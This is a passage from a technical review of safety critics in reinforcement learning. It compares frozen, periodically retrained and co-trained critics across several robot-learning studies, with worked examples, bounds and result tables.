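In that test, a new task policy was almost exactly as safe with the fixed filter as the original policy had been while the filter was learning. If Zhang and colleagues used the same starting positions as in their main test, about two in 11,000 runs of the braking problem were unsafe. The rewards were also close. In the circling task, the car's average reward was 18.5 with the fixed filter and 19.2 with the one that kept learning, a gap well within the variation between runs.

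This is the best direct evidence that freezing can be harmless, but the fixed filter faced an easier transfer than SQRL's critic because it had already finished training on the same task. Zhang and colleagues also used only three seeds. In their main tests, they evaluated the safest of three versions saved near the end of each run, so a filter that became unreliable halfway through training could still have scored well.

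The comparison would be more informative if the critic came from an easier task. Researchers could pre-train one critic, make three copies and use each to train a policy on the same new task. They would freeze one copy, retrain another after every 50,000 steps, say, and update the third continuously. They would have to repeat this with several pre-trained critics, because the differences between schedules could easily be smaller than the differences between random seeds that Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found with their cart.

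*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the middle option, retraining at intervals, but there is no matching frozen version to compare it with. The researchers train a filter inside a learned model of the robot to avoid both failures and actions whose outcomes the model can't predict with confidence. The filter then stays fixed while a task policy trains behind it and collects new data. The researchers use this data to improve the model, then retrain both the filter and the task policy from scratch.

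The experiments tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated two-legged walker, with ten seeds for each. The cart had to leave its balanced position and reach a goal close to its physical limits. The cart failed at most once per seed in all of training. On both machines, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three comparison methods.

This method freezes the filter only briefly in each round, so the result shows that a policy can train safely behind a fixed filter for a limited time. The main comparison doesn't include the first filter kept frozen throughout training, so it doesn't show how many failures the retraining prevented. Much of the safety may come from the first filter's extreme caution.

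The experiment suggests that if the researchers had permanently frozen the first filter, the cart would probably have stayed safe but might never have reached its goal. The initial data for the cart came from positions far from the goal, so the model's predictions near the goal were uncertain and the first filter kept the cart away. As new data arrived, the predictions became certain over more of the track, and the reward rose from round to round. The walker's reward was good early on but then stopped improving, so retraining seems to have helped it much less.

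This result and the hand's cautious behavior in SQRL suggest that freezing the critic can reduce reward through false rejections. These are easy to see in a reward curve when they keep the policy from reaching its goal. False acceptances are visible only if they lead to failures, and none of these studies tracked how often the gate accepted an unsafe action.

### What the failure counts miss

The studies measured safety in different ways, and the differences limit what each can reveal about a frozen critic.

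| Study | Critic or filter while the task policy trained | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Frozen, according to the pseudocode | Failures during fine-tuning |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Updated, except in one test | Total successes and failures during training, and whether recovery had begun |
| Oh and colleagues | Frozen | Total violations during training |
| Wu and colleagues | Frozen | Share of safe games for selected policies |
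| Zhang and colleagues | Updated, except in one test | Share of safe runs at the end of training |
| Eisele and colleagues | Fixed within each round, then retrained | Total failures during training |

The breakdown by Thananjeyan and colleagues comes closest to measuring false acceptances. If the recovery policy wasn't in control when a block fell, the gate had accepted the action just before. But the breakdown combines all of training into one figure, so it can't show whether these errors became more common over time. It also leaves out dangerous actions the gate accepted that happened to end well. And since the critic was learning throughout, the figures don't describe a frozen one.

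The total number of failures can fall even as the critic gets worse, because it depends on three things: how many dangerous actions the policy proposes, what share of them the gate accepts, and how often an accepted one causes a failure. Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 dangerous actions on its first day of training. The gate accepts 5% of them, and half of those cause a failure, for a total of 25. On the tenth day, the policy proposes only 100 dangerous actions, but the gate accepts 40% of them. If half of those cause a failure, the total is 20. The robot fails less often, although the critic now misses eight times as large a share of the dangerous actions.

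If the policy became bolder and proposed more dangerous actions, say 2,000 a day, a frozen critic that still missed 5% of them would allow 100 failures a day. A researcher who looked only at the number of failures would wrongly conclude that the critic had got worse.

In a simulator, researchers can measure the critic's errors directly by saving the state at each gate decision and later trying the proposed action from that state many times. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the critic estimates an accepted action's risk at 0.06. If the robot fails in 18 of 100 repeats, the gate almost certainly made a false acceptance. Testing the blocked actions in the same way would reveal the false rejections, which researchers never observe on a real robot.

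The repeats have to match what the critic is supposed to estimate. The current gated policy should choose the later actions if the critic is policy-conditioned, and the safest available policy should choose them if it is policy-independent. The safest available policy is an approximation, so some failures in the repeats may result from its flaws rather than the critic's errors. If the critic discounts later failures, the researchers have to discount them in the same way before comparing the result with the critic's estimate.

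## How is a critic trained alongside the policy?

In co-training, the critic and the task policy learn from the same runs. Each round has the same steps:

1. The task policy proposes actions, the gate passes or replaces them, and the robot records what happened.
2. A program marks which of the recorded states were failures.
3. The critic learns from the labelled records.
4. The task policy learns from its rewards and, in some methods, from the critic's estimates as well.
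5. The updated policy and critic collect the next batch of runs.

In this example, the robot has ten corners on its route and a gate that blocks risks above 10%. It starts by cutting 10% of corners, and each round of training adds 5 percentage points. For simplicity, the example ignores the gate's effect on later cuts. If the critic is updated to match the policy after every round, its risk estimate for the first cut rises from 7.4% to 10.7% by the time the policy cuts 20% of corners, and the gate starts to block that cut. If the critic is updated only every fifth round, its estimate is still 7.4% when the policy cuts 35% of corners and the true risk is 15.4%.

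### Timing, data and the next action

Methods differ in how often they update the critic. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) updates it after each batch of episodes, while *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) updates it after every step the robot takes. Frequent updates keep the critic's lag short, but they also keep changing the task policy's environment. FAITH (Zhang and colleagues) holds the gate fixed during each policy update and lets it change between updates.

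Old data can help train the critic, depending on how it is used. Each record contains a state, the action taken, and the state that followed, and it stays accurate as long as the physics doesn't change. If the training target draws the next action from the current policy, even a very old record can help the critic learn the risk under that policy.

A label that describes how the rest of the run went depends on the older policy that chose the later actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses labels of this kind. Old labels overstate the risk if the policy has since become more skilful, and understate it if the policy has become bolder. Ju and colleagues keep old failures anyway, because failures become rare as the policy improves and a critic no longer trained on them can lose the ability to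 recognise them.

The choice of next action also determines why the critic needs updating. Bharadhwaj et al. and Bethell et al. take the next action from the current task policy, so their critics are policy-conditioned and must be updated as that policy changes. Zhang et al. take it from a backup policy that tries to minimize harm. Their critic is policy-independent, so new data mainly improves its coverage.

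### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj and colleagues wanted the critic to err on the side of caution while it was still learning. They added a term to its training loss that pushes risk estimates up:

loss = α · (E_data[Q(s, a)] − E_policy[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

The last term is the usual squared error on recorded actions. The term in brackets raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for recorded actions. The weight α sets the strength of this effect.

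If the critic could set every estimate independently, the loss would be lowest at

Q(s, a) = target + α · (π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1)

where π is the action's probability under the current policy and β is its share of the records for that state. With α at 0.5, the value they used, an action that is 20% more common under the policy than in the records gets an extra 0.1 of risk. An action that is twice as common gets an extra 0.5. This suits a policy that keeps learning, because the further it moves from its old behaviour, the more the critic raises its estimates.

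However, if an action is half as common under the policy as in the records, its estimate is lowered by 0.25. The estimates are too high on average over the policy's choices but not for every action, which matters because a gate has to evaluate actions one at a time.

The gate samples up to 100 actions from the policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none is below the threshold. The threshold changes as training goes on:

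ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − recent failure rate)

Here χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode. With γ at 0.99, χ at 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate exceeds χ, the threshold is negative and no action can pass, so the robot takes the lowest-risk action in the sample.

The policy then learns from its reward minus a penalty based on the critic. Each update must keep the new policy close to the old one, with an average KL divergence of at most δ = 0.01. If an update exceeds this limit, the algorithm tries smaller steps, and after 20 failed attempts it keeps the old policy.

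Their main theorem bounds the new policy's probability of failure. With high probability,

V_new ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · A/(1 − γ)²

The term ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks with more episodes. Δ is the critic's average overestimate of how much riskier the new policy's actions are than the old policy's. A is the largest average difference in risk between the two policies' actions in any state. The last term therefore accounts for the effects of changing the policy, and the critic's overestimate is supposed to cancel that term.

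With the paper's settings, the critic's overestimate can't cancel the last term of the bound. The paper guarantees only that A is at most 2, which makes that term about 2,800. Cancelling it would require an overestimate of 28, but the critic's output is capped at 1. The bound is therefore far above 1 and doesn't limit the probability of failure. It would be useful if A were tiny, but nobody can check that before the update.

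The theorem also assumes that each update satisfies its constraints and that every executed action passes the gate. In practice, the updates are approximate and the gate stops after 100 samples. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. They also prove that total failures grow only as the square root of the amount of experience if χ shrinks on a suitable schedule, but that proof relies on the same cancellation.

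The method did better in experiments than the bound would suggest. Experiments in 2020 tested it on five simulated tasks: two in which a vehicle avoids traps, two in which an arm pushes a block, and one in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. The method cut failure rates by up to half compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better reward. Even with χ set to zero, there were quite a few failures at first, but the failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

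These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the term that raises the estimates. The closest competitor also used a safety critic, but with an ensemble of 20 networks instead of the extra term. The researchers got nearly the same performance with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, which is odd if performance depended mostly on the amount of caution.

### Do raised estimates flatten the landscape?

Bethell and colleagues object that raising estimates can make the critic a poor guide for the policy. Suppose a slow, a medium and a fast pull have risks of 10%, 30% and 60%. Adding 20 points to each preserves the differences between them. If the critic instead adds 90 points and caps the result at 100%, all three pulls are rated at 100%. A policy that follows the critic's gradient then gets no signal that slowing down would help, and a gate rejects all three.

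Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic, concentrates the caution where the critic has little to go on. For each record, it calculates how strongly the critic's parameters depend on that record, which tends to be high when there are few others like it. The push towards higher estimates is stronger for these records, and it doubles if the predicted cost is also above average. (The printed formula seems to have a sign reversed. Minimizing it would lower the estimates for untried actions, which is the opposite of what the text describes.)

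The method also tries to reduce the uncertainty itself. It picks the most uncertain records and gives each a made-up target, which is the average cost of its nearest neighbours, weighted towards the closer ones. For example, if two neighbours are at distances 1 and 3 and have costs of 0 and 0.2, the target is 0.05. A limit on how far the critic can move keeps these targets from doing too much damage.

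This works if risk changes smoothly between records. In the example where the carton catches on the shelf, every recorded pull was fairly safe, so a dangerous pull would get a low target from its neighbours. The formula as written also averages the costs of single steps, although the critic is supposed to predict the total future cost.

Bethell and colleagues compared three critics in the same learning algorithm, with five runs each. Their critics predict the total cost of an episode rather than a probability of failure. In the driving tasks, for instance, each contact with a hazard adds 0.2 to this total.

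| Task (cost budget) | Plain critic: cost / reward | Conservative critic: cost / reward | Uncertain critic: cost / reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal, 9 hazards (1.0) | 1.02 / 6.60 | 1.03 / 6.56 | 0.96 / 6.55 |
| Drive to a goal, 20 hazards (5.0) | 5.65 / 7.54 | 5.28 / 8.65 | 5.05 / 8.84 |
| Press a button, fewer hazards (5.0) | 5.96 / 5.12 | 5.57 / 5.48 | 6.02 / 6.38 |
| Press a button, more hazards (5.0) | 4.04 / 2.48 | 6.49 / 6.45 | 6.32 / 7.69 |
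| Reach with a robot arm (5.0) | 3.18 / 1.98 | 3.91 / −1.53 | 3.20 / 3.92 |
| Run at a safe speed (0.1) | 0.32 / 3.19 | 2.71 / 4.13 | 0.20 / 3.76 |

The Uncertain Safety Critic had a lower cost than the conservative critic in five of the six tasks, but many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. It stayed within the budget in only two of them. The conservative critic had a lower cost than the plain one in only two tasks, so raising the estimates didn't reliably make the robot safer here.

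The reduction in safety violations of about 40% comes from the easier button task and is relative to a learner with no safety mechanism. In that task, the conservative critic had a lower cost than the new method. The 83% reduction in gradient error is relative to the plain critic in the driving task with 20 hazards.

That gradient test supports the objection. The error was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the plain critic and 0.10 for the uncertain one. But the conservative critic had the lowest error on another measure, how well the estimates separated hazardous areas from safe ones. A gate depends more on that separation than on the slope, so flattening should hurt a critic used as a penalty more than one used only as a gate. Both methods use their critics in both ways, so the rewards and costs in the table don't show whether it does.

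The finished policies were less safe than you would expect from the training figures. In ten test runs with 20 hazards, the new method's average cost was 20.3, about four times the budget, compared with 27.0 for the conservative critic. In the easier button task, its cost was 15.9, twice the conservative critic's 7.9, but its policy pressed the right button every time, while the conservative critic's policy did so in 70% of runs. Training also took up to twice as long.

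### The loop with exact calculations

The methods so far update the critic a little and the policy a little, and hope that the two stay in step. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, asked what the loop could guarantee if each step were exact. Each round of their algorithm does three things:

1. It calculates the expected reward of the current policy from every state.
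2. It finds the policy's feasible region, the set of states from which that policy never fails.
3. It changes the policy. Inside the region, the new policy picks the most rewarding action among those that keep it inside. Outside, it picks the action that most reduces a measure of future failure.

The car driving towards a wall starts with a policy that always holds its speed, so it is safe only when standing still. In the first round, a moving car learns to brake, because braking postpones the crash for longest. A stationary car has to stay still, because moving off would take it outside the safe region. The new policy stops the car whenever there is room, so in the next round the safe region includes every state with enough room to stop. The car can now accelerate, as long as it still has room to stop afterwards.

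Yang and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks. Every action the new policy may take inside the region keeps the car inside it. They also prove that the expected reward inside the region never falls, and that the algorithm approaches the best safe policy at a steady rate. With γ at 0.9, the remaining error at least halves about every seven rounds.

The critic here is policy-conditioned, but changing the policy does no harm because the algorithm fully recalculates the region before each change and requires the new policy to respect it. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, deterministic dynamics, and exact calculations. If a neural network wrongly includes even one state where failure is inevitable, the new policy may go straight to it. The guarantee compares each policy with the next and doesn't ensure that the data can be collected safely.

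In their experiments, the algorithm had no violations on low-dimensional tasks. On high-dimensional ones it kept to the constraints better than existing methods did.

### A critic that looks half a second ahead

Ju and colleagues train a critic without the recursion. It predicts whether a four-legged robot will fall within the next H steps, and its labels come directly from the recorded run. Because the training targets don't use an estimated next action, a bad guess about one action can't spread backwards through them. But the critic learns nothing about dangers more than H steps ahead.

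Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm, trains the task policy by collecting fresh runs with the current policy and discouraging large changes in each update. In every round, the robot moves with the gate active, the program labels the new states, the critic updates, and then the policy updates. The gate makes a small correction to any action that would lower the predicted safety too quickly. A small penalty encourages the policy to propose actions that need no correction.

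The critic is an ensemble of five networks, and the gate uses the highest risk estimate among them. Safe and unsafe records go into separate stores, and 80% of each training batch comes from the unsafe one. This gives the critic more failures to learn from, but it also inflates the scores. If 1% of all states are unsafe, sampling alone would turn a true risk of 1% into a score of about 80%, though other terms in the loss change this figure. An engineer choosing a threshold therefore can't treat such a score as a probability.

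The researchers trained the robot in simulation on flat ground, with some random variation in its physics. They tested it with random command errors and sudden pushes, and on uneven ground. PPO without a gate failed quickly as the command errors became more frequent. A gate based on a learned one-step safety condition helped, and the new method kept the robot upright most often. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious.

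Under pushes, the critic missed 8.0% of unsafe cases on flat ground and 17.6% on uneven ground. An earlier fall predictor called SafeFall missed 16.8% and 24.8%, though it raised fewer false alarms. On flat ground the new critic gave about 30 steps of warning, compared with 12 for SafeFall. (The reported overall accuracy of around 60% is hard to square with error rates this low, so the figures are better for comparing the two predictors than as exact rates.)

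These tests change the physics after training has finished, so they don't measure policy drift. The command errors come closest, and Ju and colleagues describe them as simulating a worse policy. But the errors are random, whereas a policy in training changes in whatever direction earns more reward.

### FAITH

In FAITH, PPO trains the task policy on fresh runs, while the critic, backup policy and correction network keep learning from a large store of old and new records.

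The backup policy also takes control for part of some runs. Those runs go into the store, but the task policy never trains on them. The critic's training targets come from its scores for the backup policy's actions, and without these runs it would have no data on where those actions lead. When Zhang and colleagues replaced these runs with ordinary ones, the share of safe runs in their braking problem fell from 100% to an average of 84%, with large differences between the three seeds. In the circling task it fell to 98%.

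The correction network balances small corrections against low predicted harm, and the weight on harm grows during training. On the braking problem, almost no runs were safe when the maximum weight was a quarter of its normal value, but 99.99% were safe when it was half. So a critic that keeps learning doesn't help much if the gate gives its predictions too little weight.

A simulated humanoid had to walk without entering a protected area. With FAITH, it was safe in 99.95% of 4,096 runs and kept 97% of the reward it earned with no filter. Without a filter, it was safe in 80% of runs. The best hand-designed filter was as safe as FAITH but earned less reward. When the robot was also pushed hard, it was safe in 85.5% of runs with FAITH and 84.5% with the best hand-designed filter, a difference that could be due to chance.

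None of this shows that the humanoid needed continuous updates, because the researchers tested a fixed filter only on the two simpler tasks.

### How slowly must the policy change?

Even a co-trained critic is slightly out of date after each policy update. How much this matters depends on how far the update can change the probability of failure.

Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new policies in the state where they differ most. This is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. Two robots, one with each policy, can then make their random choices in such a way that they pick the same action with a probability of at least 1 − d at every step. Over T steps, the chance that they ever part ways is at most T · d, and until they do, they share the same fate. So

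change in failure probability ≤ T · d

The same limit applies to the risk of a single action, with T as the number of steps that follow it.

Training algorithms usually limit the KL divergence instead of d. d is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues use in their proof. If the KL divergence is 0.0002 in every state, d can be as high as 0.01. The bound over 100 steps is then 1, so it provides no limit.

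This bound guarantees a change of at most one percentage point only if the KL divergence is no more than about 0.00000002. If the policy draws a motor command from a bell curve of fixed width, an update could then move the centre of the curve by at most 0.02% of its standard deviation. Conservative Safety Critics used a limit 500,000 times larger.

KL divergences add up over a run, so applying Pinsker's inequality once to their sum gives a tighter bound of √(T · KL/2). With a KL divergence of 0.0002 per step, the failure probability can change by at most 10 percentage points over 100 steps. Keeping the change within one point requires a limit of 0.000002, which is still 5,000 times stricter than the one Bharadhwaj and colleagues used.

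Some tasks come close to this worst case. One example is a robot on a ledge that steps left or right at random 100 times and falls at the end if more than 50 of the steps went right. Raising the chance of a step to the right from 50% to 51% changes the policy by a KL divergence of 0.0002 per step, but it raises the chance of a fall from 46% to 54%.

Real drift may be far smaller than the bounds allow, because many changes in behaviour have little effect on safety. When the corner-cutting robot goes from cutting 10% of corners to 11%, d is 0.01. Over ten corners, the simple bound allows a change of 10 percentage points and the better one about 5. The actual risk of a fall rises by 0.4 points, from 3.9% to 4.3%, because cutting a corner rarely causes a fall. The KL divergence measures only how much the actions differ, so a limit on it is equally strict for this robot and the one on the ledge,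 however dangerous the change is.

Small changes can also add up over training. If each update changes the failure probability by at most 0.01 percentage points, 1,000 updates can change it by as much as 10 points. A critic that catches up fully with the policy after every update has to allow for only the latest change, whereas a frozen critic has to allow for all 1,000.

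## Why can a co-trained critic still go wrong?

A co-trained critic learns from the runs it gates, so its decisions determine what data it gets next. When the gate blocks an action, the critic learns nothing about what that action would have done. When training succeeds and the robot stops failing, the critic has no new failures to learn from.

### The gate selects its own data

*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in bank lending. A bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. If its model wrongly rejects a certain kind of customer, the bank therefore never gets the data to correct it, whereas it soon sees defaults if the model wrongly accepts another kind.

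Suppose a robot's gate estimates the risk of each kind of pull on the milk carton by counting spills, and blocks any pull with an estimate above 10%. The robot has tried each kind ten times. For a pull with a true risk of 5%, there is a 9% chance that at least two of those tries ended in a spill. The estimate is then 20% or more, so the gate blocks the pull, and the estimate never changes because the robot never tries that pull again. For a pull with a true risk of 30%, there is a 15% chance of at most one spill in ten tries, in which case the gate allows it. The robot then keeps trying that pull, and one or two more spills are usually enough to push the estimate over the limit and correct the error.

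So false rejections can build up over time, while each false acceptance costs an accident or two to remove.

Unlike a table of counts, a neural network can lower its estimate for a blocked pull because similar pulls went well. An old record of the pull can also help, since the recursion will lower the estimate if the robot has since learned to handle the state that followed. But an action that the gate has blocked from the start has no such record.

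*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) describes a related feedback loop that stopped learning. A simulated agent had to steer around a block using camera images, and a learned safe set limited where it could go. With fewer than 125 initial demonstrations, the agent earned no reward. The early policy often missed the goal, and training on those runs shrank the safe set. After 50 updates the set had almost vanished, and the agent stayed where it started.

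The proposed remedy, optimistic forgetting, deletes the latest 25 episodes if the agent did badly in them. With this change, the agent could learn the task from 25 demonstrations. Deleting these episodes is risky for a safety critic, because they are the most likely to contain a failure.

Pacchiano and colleagues use optimism more selectively. Before deciding on an applicant, their method retrains the model as if that applicant had already repaid, and grants the loan if the retrained model predicts repayment. When the records contain plenty of evidence against similar applicants, one invented repayment doesn't change the prediction. They found that, among applicants the original model would have rejected, the method was three to five times as likely to accept a good one as a bad one.

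That works for a bank, at least when a bad loan is scored as costing as much as a good one earns. A robot using the same method would carry out actions that its critic considers dangerous. If a fifth of the blocked actions are safe, and the method is four times as likely to release a safe action as a dangerous one, half of the actions it releases are dangerous.

### Failures the learner no longer meets

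Suppose the robot fails once in 10,000 steps, and the critic trains on batches of 256 records drawn uniformly from its buffer. A failure turns up about once every 39 batches. In most of the other batches, the critic can do well by predicting low risk everywhere, though some contain steps that led up to a failure.

The buffer's size matters too. Thananjeyan and colleagues used a buffer of 100,000 records for their block-lifting tasks, which would hold about ten failures at this failure rate. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), a full buffer discards its oldest records first. This keeps the risk model relevant to the current policy, but if the policy has become safe, most of the failures are in the oldest records.

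*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) is an early description of how a learner can forget the dangers it has learned to avoid. After a few disasters, the learner avoids them, so they become increasingly rare in the data its network trains on. Eventually the network stops predicting them, an example of catastrophic forgetting, and nothing prevents the policy from drifting back to the same mistakes. The paper illustrates this with a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember to avoid them.

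A very simple game demonstrates the problem. A player stands on a hill and moves left or right in small, slightly random steps. The player earns more reward higher up, but going past the top means falling off, which ends the episode. A standard deep Q-network, which learns the long-run reward of each action, soon found a good policy. With further training, it collapsed into always walking uphill. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, the same algorithm kept failing at a constant rate.

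The remedy was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability of a disaster within the next few steps. Whenever a disaster occurs, the program puts the states just before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. Each training batch takes half its examples from each buffer, even when disasters have become rare. The fear model's estimate, multiplied by a weight, then reduces the value that the Q-network learns for entering a state.

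On the hill, every learner with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes. On the cart, results depended on how many steps counted as "just before" a disaster. In the unsuccessful runs, the model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. A window of 20 steps worked much better.

Lipton and colleagues also tried training the Q-network more often on its recorded disasters, without a fear model, but this didn't help. Repeating the final step apparently wasn't enough, and the network also needed information about the steps leading up to it. On three Atari games, where losing a life counted as a disaster, the fear model raised the score in all three, but in the submarine game *Seaquest* the network lost lives about as often as before.

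The fear model adds a penalty but doesn't block actions, so these learners avoided disasters only when their own policies chose safe actions. A gate blocks actions the critic judges unsafe, so new failures drop out of the critic's training data even sooner. Ju and colleagues use a critic that gates actions, and they keep separate stores of safe and unsafe records for much the same reason.

### The safety paradox

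Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that a safer policy makes its own critic less accurate, which in turn makes the policy less safe.

Their theory is about feasibility functions, which are zero or less exactly in a policy's feasible region, the states from which it never fails. Their main example is

F(x) = E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from state x to the first failure. If failure never comes, γᴺ counts as zero. This is the familiar discounted risk of a policy-conditioned critic.

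The simplest way to estimate F is to start K runs from x, let each continue until it fails, and average the values of γᴺ. Let μ be the mean of N and σ its standard deviation. Their first theorem states that

expected relative error ≤ |ln γ| · σ/√K + (ln γ)² · σ²/γ^μ

Both terms of the bound grow with σ, and the second also grows with μ. A safer policy takes longer to fail, so μ rises. σ doesn't fall, by the second theorem, so the bound is higher for a safer policy.

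A random walk illustrates the second theorem. Suppose a robot starts ten steps from a ledge and moves towards it with probability p at each step, and away from it otherwise. If p is 0.6, the robot falls after 50 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 35. If p is 0.55, the average is 100 and the standard deviation about 100. (The paper's appendix gives a variance ten times too large for this example, because it multiplies by the square of the distance instead of the distance. The direction of the effect is the same.)

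The general theorem needs several assumptions:

- Some continuous measure of the distance to failure exists, and it changes by a limited amount at each step.
- In states far from failure, the time the robot takes to get one stage closer has little correlation with the time it takes from there.
- The mean and variance of the time to failure are finite.
- In the states concerned, both policies move closer to failure at least half the time.

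The last two exclude most policies we would call safe. If a policy has any chance of never failing, its average time to failure is infinite. If it usually steers away from danger, it moves closer less than half the time. The proof also has a gap, because it makes the policy safer one state at a time and assumes that the time to failure from every other state stays the same, although a run from one of those states may pass through the changed state.

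Even without these problems, a larger upper bound doesn't mean the error is larger. The real error is easy to calculate for a robot with the same chance of failing at every step, so the table uses that example, with 100 runs and γ = 0.97, the value in the paper's experiments.

| Chance of failure per step | True value of F | Bound on relative error | Typical relative error | Typical absolute error |
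|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.62 | 71% | 4% | 0.025 |
| 1% | 0.24 | about 19,000% | 11% | 0.028 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | over a billion billion % | 39% | 0.012 |

As the robot becomes safer, the relative error grows, though much more slowly than the bound does, and the absolute error ends up smaller. A gate compares an estimate with a fixed threshold, so only the absolute error matters here.

The case for the paradox is stronger when the robots get equal experience instead of an equal number of runs. With 2,000 steps, the most dangerous robot in the table completes about 100 runs and the safest completes two. The typical absolute error then rises from 0.025 to 0.086, and for the safest robot the estimate is too low about five times in six. The scarcity of failures causes this error, and the bound doesn't capture it because it keeps K constant.

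(A critic normally learns from the recursion and not from complete runs. Yang and colleagues argue that the result carries over because the training targets inherit the extra variance, but they don't derive a bound for that case.)

### A second policy that looks for failures

If the task policy no longer provides failures, another policy can. The method that Yang and colleagues propose, feasible dual policy iteration, adds a policy that learns to break the safety constraint. It builds on feasible policy iteration, the loop in which the car learned to brake before the wall. Training works like this:

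1. The task policy collects data, and its critic rates an action as feasible if the estimated risk is at most 0.1.
2. The program keeps a running average of how many actions get that rating. If the share is above 95%, the second policy switches on and collects half of the data. The total amount stays the same.
3. The second policy has its own critic and learns to choose the actions with the *highest* estimated risk, while staying close to the task policy.
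4. Both policies' records go into one buffer, with a weight for each record that corrects for which policy produced it.
5. Both critics and both policies learn from the weighted records.

The trigger depends on the critic's own estimates. A critic that underestimates danger will rate nearly everything as feasible, which starts the search for failures and helps to correct the error. But a critic that overestimates danger may never reach the 95% needed to start the search, so the method does less to correct false rejections.

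The weights correct for the second policy visiting dangerous states far more often than the task policy would. Importance weighting divides the task policy's probability of each action so far by the second policy's probability of it, then multiplies these ratios together. If a run took three actions with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 under the task policy, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 under the second, the weight is 0.25 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.125, so the record counts an eighth as much as one with a weight of 1. Strictly, the ratio for a state should account for every possible route to it, but the method uses only the route the robot took.

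Long products of this kind tend to shrink toward zero. At a ratio of 0.8 per step, the weight after 50 steps is about 0.00001. This is why the method limits the KL divergence between the two policies, in both directions. But the limit of 5 is loose, since at that distance the weight typically shrinks by a factor of about 150 at every step. Either the two policies stayed much closer than the limit required, or most of the deliberate failures received almost no weight. None of the ablations removes the weights, so it's hard to tell how much they contribute.

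The experiments used 14 simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. In eight of them a small robot or car navigates among hazards, and in six a walking, running or swimming machine has to keep to a speed limit. Each method trained for two million steps with five random seeds. Averaged over all the tasks, the new method had the fewest violations of the nine methods compared and practically the highest reward. The most useful comparison is with the same algorithm without the second policy:

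| Task | Violating steps per episode, without / with | Reward, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot drives to a goal | 0.61 / 0.09 | 26.5 / 25.8 |
| Point robot pushes a box | 0.78 / 0.44 | 19.1 / 22.7 |
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 0.09 / 0.01 | 5,351 / 5,270 |
| Two-legged walker with a speed limit | 0.01 / 0.00 | 2,787 / 2,620 |
| Hopper with a safety constraint | 2.23 / 0.33 | 2,948 / 3,119 |

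The improvement is clearest on the first task. On the box-pushing and hopping tasks, results vary so much between seeds that the difference could be chance. An ordinary learner with a penalty did slightly better at pushing the box safely, with 0.38 violating steps.

Yang and colleagues also checked the critic directly, which few other studies do. Violations made up less than 1% of the buffer on nearly every task without the second policy, and adding it raised that share about tenfold on most tasks. They then compared the critics' estimates with actual outcomes in 100,000 states on each of four navigation tasks. The errors clustered tightly around zero with the second policy and spread much more widely without it. This is better evidence for the paradox than the theorems are, although the second policy changes which states the critic trains on as well as how many failures.

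More deliberate failures don't always reduce violations. The ablations cover eight tasks, with violations measured relative to a learner with no safety method. Violations were 0.007 when the second policy was switched on at 98% feasible, 0.003 at 95% and 0.001 at 90%, but rose to 0.020 at 50%. Loosening the distance limit from 5 to 10 raised them from 0.003 to 0.060. Most of both increases came from one task, in which a car pushes a box. With the looser limit, the car also earned almost no reward on that task.

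These critics shaped the task policy during training but did not approve or block its actions, so the results don't include a false-acceptance rate. The violation figures evidently also leave out the second policy's own runs, which makes sense in a simulator because its crashes do no damage there.

### Deliberate failures on real machines

Yang and colleagues intend their method for policies that train in simulation and then move to a real machine. For learning on the machine itself, they suggest allowing safety violations only inside a model of the environment and improving that model with safe data from outside the model. The critic then depends on the model accurately predicting failures that nobody has observed.

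Some real failures are inexpensive enough to cause on purpose. In the surgical-robot experiment by Thananjeyan and colleagues, the obstacles were 3D-printed, and the researchers used simple controllers of their own design to stage collisions before the task policy started learning. A policy that learns to cause failures is harder to supervise, because it is meant to find failures its designers haven't thought of.

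Deliberate failures are easiest to justify when the damage is small, reversible and confined to the equipment. A robot can knock over an empty carton, or fall onto a mat while hanging from a harness, but it can't deliberately hit pedestrians to collect crash data. Safer staged failures may also be less like real ones. For example, a slow fall in a harness is weak evidence about a fast fall on concrete.

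A critic that learns from a graded measure of safety, such as the distance to a wall, needs this less because it can already learn a good deal from a near miss. A critic that learns only from a yes-or-no failure label gets the same label whether the policy narrowly misses the wall or stays far from it.

### A gate that keeps changing

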